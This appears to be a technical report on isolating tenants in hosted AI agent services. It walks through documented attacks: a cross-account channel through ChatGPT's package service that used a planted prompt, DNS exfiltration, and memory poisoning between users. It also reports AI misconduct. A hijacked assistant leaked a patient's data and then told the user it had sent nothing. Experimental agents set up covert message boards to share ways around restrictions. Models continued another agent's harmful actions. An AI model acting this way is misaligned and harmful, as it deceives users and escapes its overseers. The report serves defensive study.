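To prevent this, the hypervisor can give every restored copy a new *generation identifier*. Since version 5.18, Linux has been able to detect the change and reseed its own random number generator, although a copy may run for a moment before it does so. Programs that keep a separate generator in their own memory, such as those using Python's standard *random* module, may not detect the change. That module isn't meant for keys, but developers use such generators to name files and label requests, and two copies would generate the same names and labels.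 The provider can take the snapshot before such programs start, or restart them after every restore.

Passwords, access tokens and machine identifiers are duplicated in the same way. A provider must therefore take any snapshot that tenants will share before any tenant's data or credentials arrive. If the provider takes a snapshot of a session in progress, for example to free memory while a lawyer is at lunch, that snapshot belongs to the lawyer's domain. The provider must restore it only in that domain and delete it when the session ends.

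Restored copies may also share physical memory, because a host can save space by keeping one set of the snapshot's unchanged pages for every sandbox to read. Tenants cannot change each other's data this way, but sharing pages brings back the cache-timing leak that seL4 prevents by keeping every domain's pages separate.

### A shared clipboard between ChatGPT accounts

Check Point Research published Alexey Bukhteyev's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* on 8 September 2026. The report is about the containers where ChatGPT runs code. Containers belonging to different accounts couldn't contact each other and had no ordinary access to the internet.

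But code often needs extra software. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found in January that the containers blocked general web requests but let two standard installers, pip and npm, download packages through internal services. The service in Check Point's report was a copy of JFrog Artifactory, a program for storing and distributing software packages.

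IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that Artifactory lets users attach *properties*, which are name-value pairs, to stored files. A ChatGPT container needed only to download packages, but the credentials inside it could also change some of these properties. Check Point wrote a test property on a file from one account and read it back from another. Anyone with a ChatGPT container could therefore leave a message for anyone else's container without stealing a password or gaining extra privileges.

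A message is harmless if nobody looks for it. The attack therefore also needed an instruction in the victim's session, and worked as follows:

1. The attacker plants the instruction. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways: the victim pastes in a malicious prompt, opens a shared conversation that contains one, or uses a custom version of ChatGPT with the instruction in its configuration.
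2. From a different account, the attacker writes a command in a property whose name the instruction specifies.
3. The victim sends an ordinary message. ChatGPT answers it, and also runs code that reads the property.
4. ChatGPT carries out the command using the session's existing permissions. In the demonstration, it read email from the victim's Gmail account.
5. The victim's container writes the result in another property, and the attacker's container collects it.

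The visible answer did not mention the second task. The only sign of it was a small label, "Talked to Gmail", according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026). The label appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail, so the victim could not use it to stop the access.

The attack depended on several conditions, so an attacker couldn't choose any account and read its mail. The two accounts' containers had to reach the same copy of Artifactory with credentials that allowed writing, and a property written by one account had to be visible to the other. The victim had to bring the planted instruction into a session, and the model had to follow it. The victim also had to have connected Gmail, with settings that let ChatGPT read mail without asking. According to eSecurity Planet, OpenAI offers an "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app does anything.

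Given those conditions, the possible targets included not only email but also, according to IlSoftware.it, the conversation's history, files in the container and other connected services, such as Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and GitHub. TechRadar reports that Check Point called the flaw a "coerced insider". The description is fair because every access to the victim's data came from an agent that was authorized to make it.

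OpenAI retired the Artifactory service, and the channel had closed by the time Check Point finished its report. Replacing the containers with microVMs would not have closed it. A microVM stops code from reaching a neighbour through the kernel, but these containers sent ordinary requests to a service they were allowed to use.

OpenAI's own experimental agents had found a similar path during the internal security evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. They wrote files to a package service of the same type and used it as a message board, according to IlSoftware.it. They later got the service to make internet requests for them. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, which counted roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. The evaluation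 involved different flaws and no outside attacker, but it is good evidence that agents can discover such a channel themselves and use it heavily.

### When a service joins two domains

These cases follow one rule: a service that two domains can reach joins them if one can change something in it that the other can observe. To apply the rule, write *W(A)* for everything that domain *A* can change in the services it can reach, and *R(B)* for everything in those services that can affect what domain *B* sees. Information can flow from *A* to *B* whenever

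*W(A) ∩ R(B) ≠ ∅*,

which means that at least one item is in both sets. To keep the two firms apart in both directions, the provider has to make *W(A) ∩ R(B)* and *W(B) ∩ R(A)* both empty. Artifactory's properties were in all four sets.

An attacker can steal data through a one-way channel if the victim's container can write somewhere that the attacker can read. Check Point's attacker communicated in both directions, sending new commands and receiving the answers, but a planted instruction could specify the data to steal from the start.

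Permission settings are a poor guide to what belongs in *W*, because a request can change a service without permission to write to it. An October talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026) described a way to send data out of ChatGPT using the login limits of a shared JFrog package manager. The service temporarily locked out a user after too many login attempts, and the lockout was visible everywhere. The speakers used the lockout timers as signals to carry data in one direction at a time. Lampson's example of two programs that signal through a file lock works in much the same way.

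Counters, queues, quotas and caches all belong in *W* if a request can alter them. Suppose a package service downloads a rare package when someone first requests it and keeps a copy. The bidder's agent can then send a bit to the target's agent, even though neither has permission to write anything. The bidder's agent signals a one by requesting the package or a zero by not requesting it, and the target's agent reads the bit by requesting the same package and measuring the delay.

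The rule also applies to services behind other services. If each firm has its own package service but both services fetch from a common store that records recent requests, information can still pass between the firms through that store. The shared service may also belong to a third party. Wu and colleagues describe a public wiki where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems made about 18,000 posts, some of which shared answers and ways around restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged that agents used a public wiki as a message board.

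### Name lookups and a forwarded login

A provider can block web traffic but overlook the domain name system (DNS), which translates domain names into network addresses. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) found this gap in ChatGPT's containers, which couldn't connect to outside machines directly but could still make DNS lookups.

Code in a container could leak a secret through DNS lookups, as in the Claude Code attack that used *ping*. It could split the secret into pieces and look up names containing them in a domain whose server the attacker runs. A full name can have up to 253 characters. If 200 of them carry five bits each, one lookup carries 125 bytes, and a 2,000-word memo of about 12,000 bytes takes roughly 100 lookups.

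A single malicious prompt started the leak, and every later message in the conversation could add to it. In one demonstration, a custom version of ChatGPT acting as a doctor interpreted a patient's laboratory results and sent the patient's name and its medical assessment to the researchers' server. When the user asked whether it had sent the data anywhere, it said no. Check Point Research suggests that the model didn't recognise the lookups as a transfer because it assumed that the container couldn't send data out.

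The server's replies could carry commands, so the researchers could also control the container remotely, bypassing the model and its safety checks. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

In the flaw that Sand Security disclosed in July 2026, the platform itself put a secret into the wrong sandbox. Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses, let customers preview an agent in a sandbox and share a link to the preview. When a signed-in visitor opened the link, the preview feature forwarded the visitor's session cookie into the sandbox, according to Openmatter's *Industry Updates*. This cookie proves that a browser has logged in, so anyone who copies it can act as that user.

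An attacker could therefore create an agent in their own account, send the link to someone at another company and collect the cookie when that person clicked it. The Hacker News reports that this gave access to the victim's private chats, documents and model credentials, and to administrative control if the victim was an administrator. Even if the sandbox confined the attacker's code perfectly, the code received the cookie, which let the attacker log in from outside. Writer fixed the flaw, in part by no longer passing the cookie to the preview. A provider should check what its own software puts into a sandbox as carefully as it checks what the sandbox can reach.

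### Evaluation runs that share a workspace

Developers often test agents by running many tasks in parallel and treating the results as independent. Wu and colleagues examined 14 such set-ups in public code and found that some runs could affect each other.

SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, gives result files from different attempts different names, but its scoring program uses the same working directory for attempts at the same task that share an output folder. In a direct test of the scoring functions, one attempt overwrote another's files. A score could therefore reflect the wrong attempt even if no agent had tried to cheat.

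The researchers also tested the default Docker set-up of mini-SWE-agent, a small coding agent. Docker runs programs in containers and by default connects them to a common network. The researchers started a small server in one container and used a second container to read three freshly generated markers from it. When they disabled the second container's network, the transfer failed. Harbor, a testing tool, creates a separate network for each run, and a direct connection between two of its containers also failed. Inspect, a third tool, turns networking off in the container settings it generates.

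These tests did not use a language model, and the researchers gave the receiving container the sender's address. The results show that a path exists, but not how often an agent would find it.

In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues tested how agents respond to another agent's unsafe work. They gave four model configurations the history of a session in which an agent was about to take a harmful action, followed by the word "Continue". The models took the harmful action in 40–95% of the 20 scenarios, compared with 0–5% during normal tasks. Direct requests for the same action worked less often, by 5 to 45 percentage points. The history appeared as the agent's own work in progress, so a note on a shared message board might be less persuasive. Even so, a path between sandboxes may pose more risk than an agent's behaviour in isolation would suggest.

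### Read-only mirrors, separate services and a controlled exit

Both law firms could get packages from a *read-only mirror*, a collection of approved packages that only the provider can update. The credentials in the sandboxes would allow only downloads, which would have prevented Check Point's attack. The provider should fill the mirror in advance, so that no tenant's request changes what it contains, and keep separate login limits and other counters for each tenant. An agent that needs a package outside the collection has to wait for someone to approve it. Two tenants downloading at the same time can still slow each other down.

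Some services have to accept writes to be useful, such as a test database or a store for a firm's own code. The provider can run a separate copy of these for each tenant, or for each legal matter if the firm's matters need to stay apart. Agents can then write whatever they like, because nothing outside their own domain will read it. The extra copies use more memory and need more maintenance. The two approaches work well together if the provider keeps large public packages in one read-only mirror and puts notes, properties and private packages in the tenant's own service.

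The provider also has to control where a sandbox can send data. The safest setting is no network at all. In their experiment, Wu and colleagues ran each agent in a new container without external network access and with a read-only system disk. A small relay on the host passed requests to the model and added the credentials, which never entered the container.

Most agents need some outside services, so the provider can send all traffic through one gateway that applies each tenant's rules. The gateway should look up domain names itself, and only for approved destinations. Otherwise, the sandbox can leak data through DNS lookups even if the gateway blocks every connection.

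A list of approved addresses isn't enough when many customers use the same address. Willison notes that Anthropic, in its account of its sandboxes, reports having missed the risk of data theft through its file-upload address. An agent might need that address for legitimate work, but an attacker with an account there can plant an instruction that includes the attacker's access key. The agent then uses that key to upload the file to the attacker's account through the approved address. The gateway therefore has to restrict which account the sandbox uses as well as which address it contacts.

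AWS's Strands Box, an open-source sandbox released as a preview for Mac computers, has a gateway that can help keep service keys from the agent. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) explains that the agent holds only a placeholder for each configured service's key, which the gateway replaces with the real key as the request leaves. Code that prints all its settings therefore shows the placeholder instead of the real key. The gateway would also need a rule to reject any key the agent supplies from elsewhere, to stop uploads to an attacker's account.

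Strands Box checks shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic against one set of rules, and refuses anything that no rule allows. It records all four in one history, so a rule can depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, a rule can block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file from a directory of customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python program. A hosted version would need a separate history for each tenant. If two tenants shared a limit of three messages in ten minutes, each could tell from a refusal that the other had been sending.

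The history is incomplete because it leaves out reads of files that an operator lets the agent access directly. The operating system enforces the permissions on those files, but the policy engine gets no record that the agent read them. A rule about confidential documents therefore works only if the agent has to open them through a checkpoint. Marc Brooker of AWS also acknowledges that the interpreters and network interceptors add complex code that users have to trust, and that a bug in this code could let an agent bypass the rules.

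## Separating and clearing agent memory and tool accounts

A provider can destroy a sandbox when a session ends, but an agent's long-term memory has to outlast the session. The bidder's firm wants its agent to remember on Thursday what a partner said on Monday, including the most its client will pay for Harcourt Mills. The provider has to keep the agent's note of this away from the target's firm for as long as the note exists. When the matter closes, the provider has to delete the note and everything the agent derived from it.

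### Where to put the scope check

Suppose the provider's memory service stores the note as item 17, with a scope that gives only the bidder's firm access. The provider could give each firm a separate store. It could keep both firms' items in one store and have the database apply a scope filter to every query. Or it could search the whole store and check the results before passing them to the agent.

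Any of these designs works if every route to the data includes the right step. But a memory service usually has several routes, such as search, lookup by identifier, export, and a background job that writes summaries. Suppose a programmer adds the lookup route and forgets about scope. The target's agent has seen the number 17 in an error report and asks for that item:

| Design | What the faulty lookup does | What the target's agent gets |
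|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | Looks for item 17 in the store that the request names | Nothing, if the login it uses opens only the target's store; the note, if one login opens every store |
| One store, filter in the database | Asks the database for item 17 | Nothing, because the database adds the filter itself; the note, if the route uses an account exempt from the filter |
| Check after retrieval | Fetches item 17 and returns it | The note |

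With separate stores or a database filter, the programmer's omission exposes the note only if the route's login also has too much access. Background jobs often have such a login, because a job that summarises everyone's memory needs to read all of it. The provider can avoid this by running a separate copy of the job for each firm, with that firm's login.

Checking after retrieval has another weakness, even if no route omits the check. Write *M* for all the items in the store, *P* for the items that the user may read, and *Topₖ(q, X)* for the *k* items in *X* that best match a query *q*. A filter that runs before the ranking returns

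*Topₖ(q, P)*,

whereas a check that runs afterwards returns

*Topₖ(q, M) ∩ P*.

The second result depends on other tenants' items, which can take up places in the ranking. Suppose the target's lawyer searches for "Harcourt Mills offer price" in a service that always fetches five items, and gets only one back although the firm has several notes on the subject. The lawyer can infer that somebody else has four notes that match better. Every permission check worked, but the search still fails the noninterference test, as the shared memory allocator did.

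Removing other users' notes after retrieval also makes memory less useful, because those notes have already taken places in the search results. In *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026), a filter of this kind left the agent with no memory in 44 to 48 of 60 tasks, because most of the retrieved notes belonged to other people. Fetching more items before filtering would reduce this loss, but the results would still depend on other tenants' data.

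### Which keys could read what in MemClaw

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested search and direct lookup on MemClaw, a live memory service that some of them built. MemClaw divides each tenant's agents into groups called fleets. An item's scope can be one agent, one fleet or the whole tenant. The researchers used a single tenant, so their results are relevant to separating legal matters within one firm but don't show whether MemClaw would keep two firms separate.

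The test used four fleets of six agents. One agent in each fleet wrote two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself alone. All 24 agents then tried to get each of the eight secrets, which made 192 attempts. The scopes permitted 28 of these and ruled out the other 164.

On 30 May 2026, direct lookup returned the secret in all 164 cases that the scopes ruled out. The lookups used a key that covers the whole tenant by design, and MemClaw had no way to tell which agent was asking, so the result is not a complete failure. It does show that anyone with a tenant key and an item's identifier can read the item, so a provider that gives every agent the tenant key has no real separation between fleets.

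A smaller test with keys tied to individual agents revealed an actual fault. Each key has a trust level. Level 1 lets an agent write to its own fleet, and reading another fleet's items requires level 2. An agent at level 1 requested another fleet's item and received it. MemClaw had correctly identified the agent, but the lookup code checked only the tenant.

The developers fixed this the next day. In a repeat test, all 36 attempts by level 1 agents to read other fleets' items failed, and all 36 attempts by level 2 agents succeeded. A refused lookup now returns "not found", so it doesn't reveal that the item exists.

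MemClaw's search had a separate problem. It returned the secret in 72 of the 164 cases (44%) where it should have withheld it, and missed it in four of the 28 where it should have returned it. Margalit and colleagues again used the tenant key for this test, but named the searching agent's fleet in each request so that MemClaw could filter by it. They do not report fixing search or repeating the test with the agents' own keys.

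In another experiment, agents searched for 40 new facts that belonged to a different fleet and found none of them in 80 attempts. The paper doesn't state which key these searches used or why they leaked nothing when the earlier ones had leaked so often. Even setting aside the earlier leaks, 80 attempts without a leak are consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 4.6%, so an operator should treat MemClaw's search as unrepaired until someone tests it again with agents' own keys.

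### Contamination without an attacker

Colleagues at a firm may want their agents to share a memory so that each can benefit from the others' work, but one person's habits can then change another person's answers. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this unintentional cross-user contamination.

In one example, a hospital employee asks an agent for the three most frequent procedures, counting each procedure only once per patient. The agent saves the question with the database code it wrote. When a colleague later asks for the three most frequent procedures without that condition, the agent reuses the saved code and gives the colleague the wrong ranking.

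The researchers wrote 34 harmless conventions of this kind and paired each with up to three later tasks, which the agent could solve correctly when the convention wasn't in memory. They ran every pair three times with GPT-4o. They then repeated the experiment with a cleaning step, in which a language model rewrites each record before the agent saves it. The cleaner keeps the task and removes personal preferences, or saves nothing if it can't separate the two.

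| Data | What the users shared | Contaminated runs | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III hospital records | Saved questions and code | 60% | 41% |
| eICU hospital records | Saved questions and code | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | Conversation history | 57% | 6% |

These rates are high partly because the researchers chose later tasks that resembled the earlier ones, so that the agent would retrieve the saved record. They measure how often a retrieved convention does damage, but not how often colleagues' questions overlap in this way at a real firm.

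The damage is also hard to notice. On the eICU data without cleaning, 98% of the failures were wrong answers, and in the other 2% the agent gave no answer.

Cleaning worked well on conversations but left many conventions in saved code. For example, one user asked how much a patient's breathing rate had changed and wanted only the size of the change. The cleaner removed that preference from the saved question, but the saved code still subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. A later user who wanted the change from the first reading to the last got 26 instead of −1.

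A rounding rule may be in one line of code, where a checker could look for it, but a convention about how to count or combine records can shape the whole program. Cleaning reduced contamination from these conventions only from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% on eICU. Yang and colleagues suggest keeping the cleaned description of a task and having the agent write fresh code each time. A law firm could do the same with spreadsheets, since their formulas may contain one client's assumptions. But the agent would then lose much of the time it saves by reusing earlier work.

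### Deliberate poisoning between users

A malicious user can exploit the same weakness. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that serve several people in a group workspace and keep a single shared history. The attacker sends ordinary-looking messages that leave a harmful rule in the history, and the agent later follows it while working for someone else.

Many defences against prompt injection try to separate the user's instructions from instructions hidden in documents. They offer little help here, because the attacker is a user and the agent is supposed to follow users' instructions. The researchers compared the two kinds of attack on four models from 2025. Standard injections through documents and tool results succeeded at most 3.8% of the time. Poisoning by another user was usually far more successful, as these averages over three simulated workplaces show:

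| Model | Attack success | With a filter for injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 18.8% | 6.8% |

When the agent was handling five tasks at once, most successful attacks affected at least four of them. Patlan and colleagues reproduced the problem in two real products, Continua and ElizaOS, using their own accounts on a private server. Newer models may resist these particular messages better, but a provider can't rely on that while one person's messages stay in the context for everyone else's tasks.

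As a defence, the researchers had a small model sort users into groups by task and showed the agent only the current group's history. No attack succeeded in any of the three workplaces. But success on ordinary tasks fell from 81.3% to 66.7% in the Slack workplace, where sorting errors could hide messages that the agent needed. The method also doesn't protect users from an attacker in their own group. A law firm already keeps a list of who is working on which matter, so the provider can avoid the sorting errors by using that list to decide whose messages enter the context.

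### Other people's passwords

Memory can also contain logins for outside services. An agent that retrieves the wrong login may read another user's email or spend their money. A paper by So and colleagues separates this failure into three events: another user's login reaches the prompt, the agent uses it, and the other user's account changes.

In an experiment in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, one shared memory held 763 past logins. In the main configuration, the agent retrieved five notes for each task. For 84.7% of the apps the tasks required, those notes included another user's login. The rate varied from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, and only a separate store for each user eliminated the problem.

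Agents rarely used these logins. One DeepSeek model used them in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in three of 60 with another. The researchers therefore built a stress test in which the memory lacked the user's own login for one app and contained someone else's, presented as the user's. Each of the seven models used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15.

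This test was meant to provoke errors, so its rates don't predict how often errors happen in practice. But an employee who has just joined a team with a shared memory could plausibly face the same conditions. When the researchers added the user's own login alongside the wrong one, misuse fell from 31 of 35 runs to one with the DeepSeek model and to none with Claude Sonnet 5.

Naming the owner helped almost as much. Adding "Earlier session for" and the owner's name to the start of an otherwise identical, unnamed note about an earlier login cut misuse from 92 runs to 1 across 305 matched pairs. A label at the end of the line was less reliable. It cut misuse from 28 runs to none with Grok 4.7, but only from 31 to 28 with Claude Sonnet 5.

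When a memory named the wrong owner for a login, the models often relied on that name. In one memory format, they used a stranger's login in 30 and 32 of 35 runs when the memory listed the current user as the login's owner. The provider should therefore take the owner's name from the authenticated session in which the agent saved the login, rather than letting a model infer it later.

Ordinary testing can miss these errors. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official task check while using another person's account. In one, it bought the right earbuds with someone else's saved card.

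Owner names influence the model without restricting what it can do, as So and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger design stores logins in a vault instead of in memory, like the vault used for Anthropic's hosted agents. Each law firm should also have its own account with every outside service, and so should each legal matter if matters must be kept separate. If both firms' agents sent mail from one account, either agent could find the other firm's messages there, however well the memory service separated the two firms.

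### Letting the model choose what to share

Some systems give each user's agent a private memory, add a shared one, and let the model decide where to store each fact. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tests how well models make that decision. Its benchmark has 265 workplace scenarios, such as assigning work, scheduling events and discharging patients. For every fact, it records whether the task requires it and which users may know it. For example, a colleague arranging a meeting may need to know that someone is busy at ten, but not that they have a medical appointment.

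In the main test of memory, each user had an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents consulted each other directly. Adding private and shared memory increased the proportion of necessary facts that they gathered by 14 to 25 percentage points. It also increased the proportion of restricted facts that became available to the wrong user's agent, from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the prompt emphasised privacy.

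Part of the increase arises because Gupta and colleagues count a fact in the shared memory as a violation if the wrong user's agent can read it, whether or not the agent does. That is a reasonable standard for a law firm, which wouldn't accept a confidential price in a shared folder just because nobody had opened it yet. Agents disclosed irrelevant information in messages to each other less often, but mainly because they could look things up in memory and sent fewer messages.

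Better models didn't solve the problem. The tests covered eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Each user had a separate agent with no long-term memory, and in 80% to 100% of runs the agents either disclosed something they shouldn't have or failed to gather a necessary fact.

The models were good at leaving out personal facts unrelated to the task. In a test with one GPT-5.6 Sol agent, only 0.2% of these were passed on, compared with 36% of the private details attached to a relevant fact, such as the reason for an absence. An agent at the bidder's firm could easily make this mistake with a note that gives the date of a board meeting and the price the board will discuss. Saving the date and the price as separate items, each with its own scope, would let the provider's software share the date without relying on the model to remove the price.

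### What users gain from shared memory

Users may be able to benefit from sharing without giving up all their privacy. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built ShareMem, a system that shares methods between users but keeps preferences in each user's own memory. For example, a shared method for writing code might include a step to look up the user's naming convention, without including anyone's convention.

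They compared ShareMem with an otherwise similar system in which each agent could use only its own user's experience. ShareMem produced modest gains with all four models they tried:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Gain from sharing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | Correct steps on websites | 2.35–4.10 points |
| VitaBench 2.0 | Average success at personal assistance tasks | 1.25–2.46 points |
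| MemoryCode | Following a user's coding rules | 0.16–2.91 points |

The researchers also tried sharing preferences, each labeled with the user it belonged to. Every model's average scores on VitaBench and MemoryCode were lower than with ShareMem. For three of the four models, MemoryCode scores were also lower than when agents had only their own user's preferences and no saved methods, although for one of the three the difference was tiny.

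The Mind2Web comparison gave sharing an advantage because the researchers withheld each user's own experience of the website in question. Hu and colleagues found that sharing helps most when a user has little relevant experience, so a new employee would probably gain more than someone who has done the same work for years.

These gains of a few points can't be meaningfully subtracted from the contamination rates of 57–71%, because they come from different tasks. A firm has to weigh the work saved by a slightly higher success rate against the risk that one leaked price loses the client the deal. For two rival firms, the provider should share nothing that the agents write. Sharing methods within a firm is more attractive, but ShareMem relies on a language model to remove personal details, and its benchmarks measure task success rather than whether information stays secret. A person should review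 a method before agents on other matters can use it.

### Leaks from a store with only one user

Even a memory store that only one user can read may leak through that user's tools, because agents often put remembered information into tool requests. When an agent books a medical appointment, for example, it may send the clinic's service the user's health conditions along with the preferred time. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious tool can exploit this to collect a user's memory piece by piece. Separating users' memories doesn't stop the attack, because every lookup comes from the right user's agent.

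The researchers tested it on stores of 200 records, using an agent based on GPT-5-mini. The tool collected 80% of the records when 200 user requests called it, and 47% when 20 did. They also built test agents on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, and put their own data in the memory. The tool collected 29.5% to 67.5% of those records, depending on the platform and how often users called it. If users log in to the tool, its operator can also match the stolen records to named people.

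Instructions and filters reduced the leak but didn't stop it. A warning in the agent's system prompt cut the share of stolen records from 80% to 32.5%, and having a second model screen the tool's replies cut it to 54%.

Gao and colleagues recommend restricting memory by tool as well as by user. A tool could then receive an item *m* only if

*user u may read m* and *tool t may receive m*.

The calendar tool at the bidder's firm would get meeting dates but not prices. The provider has to apply this rule to the contents of each tool call as well as to memory searches, because the agent may already have retrieved the price to draft a letter before it calls the calendar. The provider can start each call from a fresh context that contains only the permitted items, as Pirch and colleagues suggest, or use labels that follow the data from memory into the request.

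### Deleting one fact from every copy

The provider also has to be able to clear memory. Suppose a partner at the bidder's firm tells the agent on Monday that the client will pay at most £42 a share. On Friday, the client asks the firm to delete the figure. By then it may exist in many places:

| Copy | How the figure got there | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Each prompt in Monday's session repeats the conversation | End the session and delete the figure from its log, so that no new process resumes with it |
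| Memory entry | The agent saved a note | Delete the note and its earlier versions |
| Embedding | The memory service indexed the note for search | Delete the entry from the index, and rebuild the index if it retains deleted entries |
| Summary | A nightly job wrote that the client's limit is "in the low forties" | Delete the summary and write a new one from the remaining notes |
| Files | The agent used the figure in a spreadsheet and a script | Delete the files or recreate them without it |
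| Logs | Tool requests and error reports included the note | Delete or redact them, if record-keeping duties allow |
| Backups | The provider copied its storage on Tuesday night | Wait for the backup to expire, or destroy its encryption key |
| Open connections | A background worker loaded the note and is still running | Stop the worker and close its connections |
| Access tokens | The agent can find the figure again in the partner's email | Revoke the token, or restrict what it can read |

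Model servers may hold further copies in prefix caches and saved recurrent states, which the provider has to clear as well.

When two stored items contradict each other, the MemClaw service marks the older one as outdated but doesn't delete it. In Margalit and colleagues' tests, the marking worked in all 90 cases where the service had accepted both items, but the researchers could still fetch the outdated item by its identifier.

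The service often didn't accept both. Its duplicate check rejected 206 of 400 writes, partly because a correction usually resembles the statement it corrects and partly because the researchers' test program wrote repetitive text. They didn't measure the two causes separately. If the partner changes the limit from £42 to £45, MemClaw may reject the new note as a copy of the old one, and the agent will keep using £42.

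A search for "42" won't find a summary that says "in the low forties". To delete derived copies, the provider needs a record of which items the agent made from which. Write *C(x)* for everything made directly from item *x*. Deleting *x* completely means deleting

*x*, everything in *C(x)*, everything made from those items, and so on

until there is nothing further to follow. If an item also draws on other sources, the provider can rebuild it from the sources that remain.

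MemClaw can store links from derived items to their originals. In a test with 50 chains of four items, following the links from the last item to the first recovered every chain, with the right author for each item. But the test program supplied all the links. If an agent doesn't add a link, the provider can't trace the copy. Deletion also needs links in the opposite direction, from an original to everything derived from it.

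The links should also cover code and spreadsheets, because a preference can remain in a program after the words that expressed it are gone, as in Yang and colleagues' breathing-rate example. Planted instructions can also survive summarising. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a single use of the malicious tool could leave instructions in long-term memory that restarted the theft in later sessions. The tool still collected about 70% of the records with two memory systems that summarise or reflect on what they store. Starting a new session therefore doesn't clear this kind of attack, and the provider has to find and delete the planted item and anything derived from it.

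Backups are hard to clear because a provider usually can't edit one record inside them. The provider can encrypt each matter's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the matter closes, which makes every backup copy unreadable at once. To delete a single fact from a matter that is still open, it can keep a list of the identifiers of deleted records and delete those records again whenever it restores a backup. The list should contain only identifiers, because including the deleted fact would create another copy of it.

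Deleting a saved password from memory doesn't change the password, so anyone who copied it can still log in. The firm has to change it at the outside service. The provider should also close existing connections after revoking a token, because some services check a token only when a connection opens.

An agent that still has the figure in its context can save it again after the provider deletes it. The provider should therefore stop the relevant sessions, workers and scheduled jobs first, then revoke tokens and close connections, and only then delete the stored copies. Before restarting anything, it can check the deletion by searching for the figure in several phrasings and trying to fetch the old items by identifier.

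Nobody can recall an email once the agent has sent it. For data the provider controls, if each matter has its own store, files, encryption key and tool accounts, the provider has to trace individual copies only when a client wants to remove one fact and keep the rest.

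## Allowing some information to cross a boundary

The provider can give the two law firms separate processors, caches, sandboxes and memory stores, but a takeover requires the firms to deal with each other. Suppose the bidder's agent has to send the target's agent an offer for Harcourt Mills and arrange a meeting. The offer price and meeting date have to cross the boundary, but the client's £42 limit must not. Partitioning can't make that distinction because it treats everything in a domain alike.

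Information-flow control can allow some information to cross a boundary. It attaches a *label* to each piece of data, and software outside the model checks the label before the data goes anywhere.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

A label records who may read the data and who could have influenced it. The first part protects secrecy. The second tracks trustworthiness, which researchers call *integrity*. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write both parts as sets of people. When an agent combines items *x* and *y*, the result *xy* gets

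*readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)* and *writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)*.

When two items are combined, only people who may read both may read the result, and anyone who could have written either item could have influenced the result. Combining data can therefore make a label stricter but never looser.

Two classical models, which Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, apply to agents, supply the rules for reading and writing. Under Bell and LaPadula's model for secrecy, a program may read only what it has clearance for, and may write only to places whose readers have clearance for everything it has read. Biba's model for integrity stops untrusted data from influencing anything that requires trustworthy input. For an agent, reading means adding data to the model's context, and writing usually means calling a tool. Costa and colleagues turn the rules into two checks before each tool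 call:

- The agent may send a message only if *recipients ⊆ readers(message)*.
- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the call.

The first check doesn't stop a planted instruction from hijacking the agent, but it limits where the hijacked agent can send secrets.

### One label for a whole session

Suppose the bidder's agent reads three items in one session:

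| Item | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's preference for short letters | Anyone | Yes |
| The client's email setting the £42 limit | The bidder's team | Yes |
| A web page about Harcourt Mills | Anyone | No |
| The session after reading all three | The bidder's team | No |

If the session has a single label, the agent can no longer send anything to the target's firm, not even a note about the length of letters. It can't book a meeting room either, if the provider counts bookings as consequential. The label can't be relaxed later, because any word the model writes might depend on anything in its context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also warns that such labels quickly become too restrictive.

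Costa and colleagues measured how keeping one label per session affected task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. With GPT-4o and no attack, completion fell from 98.8% to 37.5% for banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20% for tasks in the Slack messaging app. It barely fell for travel tasks, because the policy let many of their tools run after the agent had read untrusted text.

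### A mediator between applications

One way to stop labels from mixing is to use several contexts and control the messages between them. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, give each application its own process, model instance and memory, together called a *spoke*. Spokes communicate only through a trusted *hub*. If a lawyer asks the system to email a file from a cloud drive, it works as follows:

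1. The hub plans the task. It selects the email application and notes that the drive application may have to help.
2. With the lawyer's permission, the hub gives the email spoke the request and any data it needs.
3. The email spoke asks the hub for a way to fetch files. The hub replies with a fixed format for the request and the response, without revealing which application will do the work.
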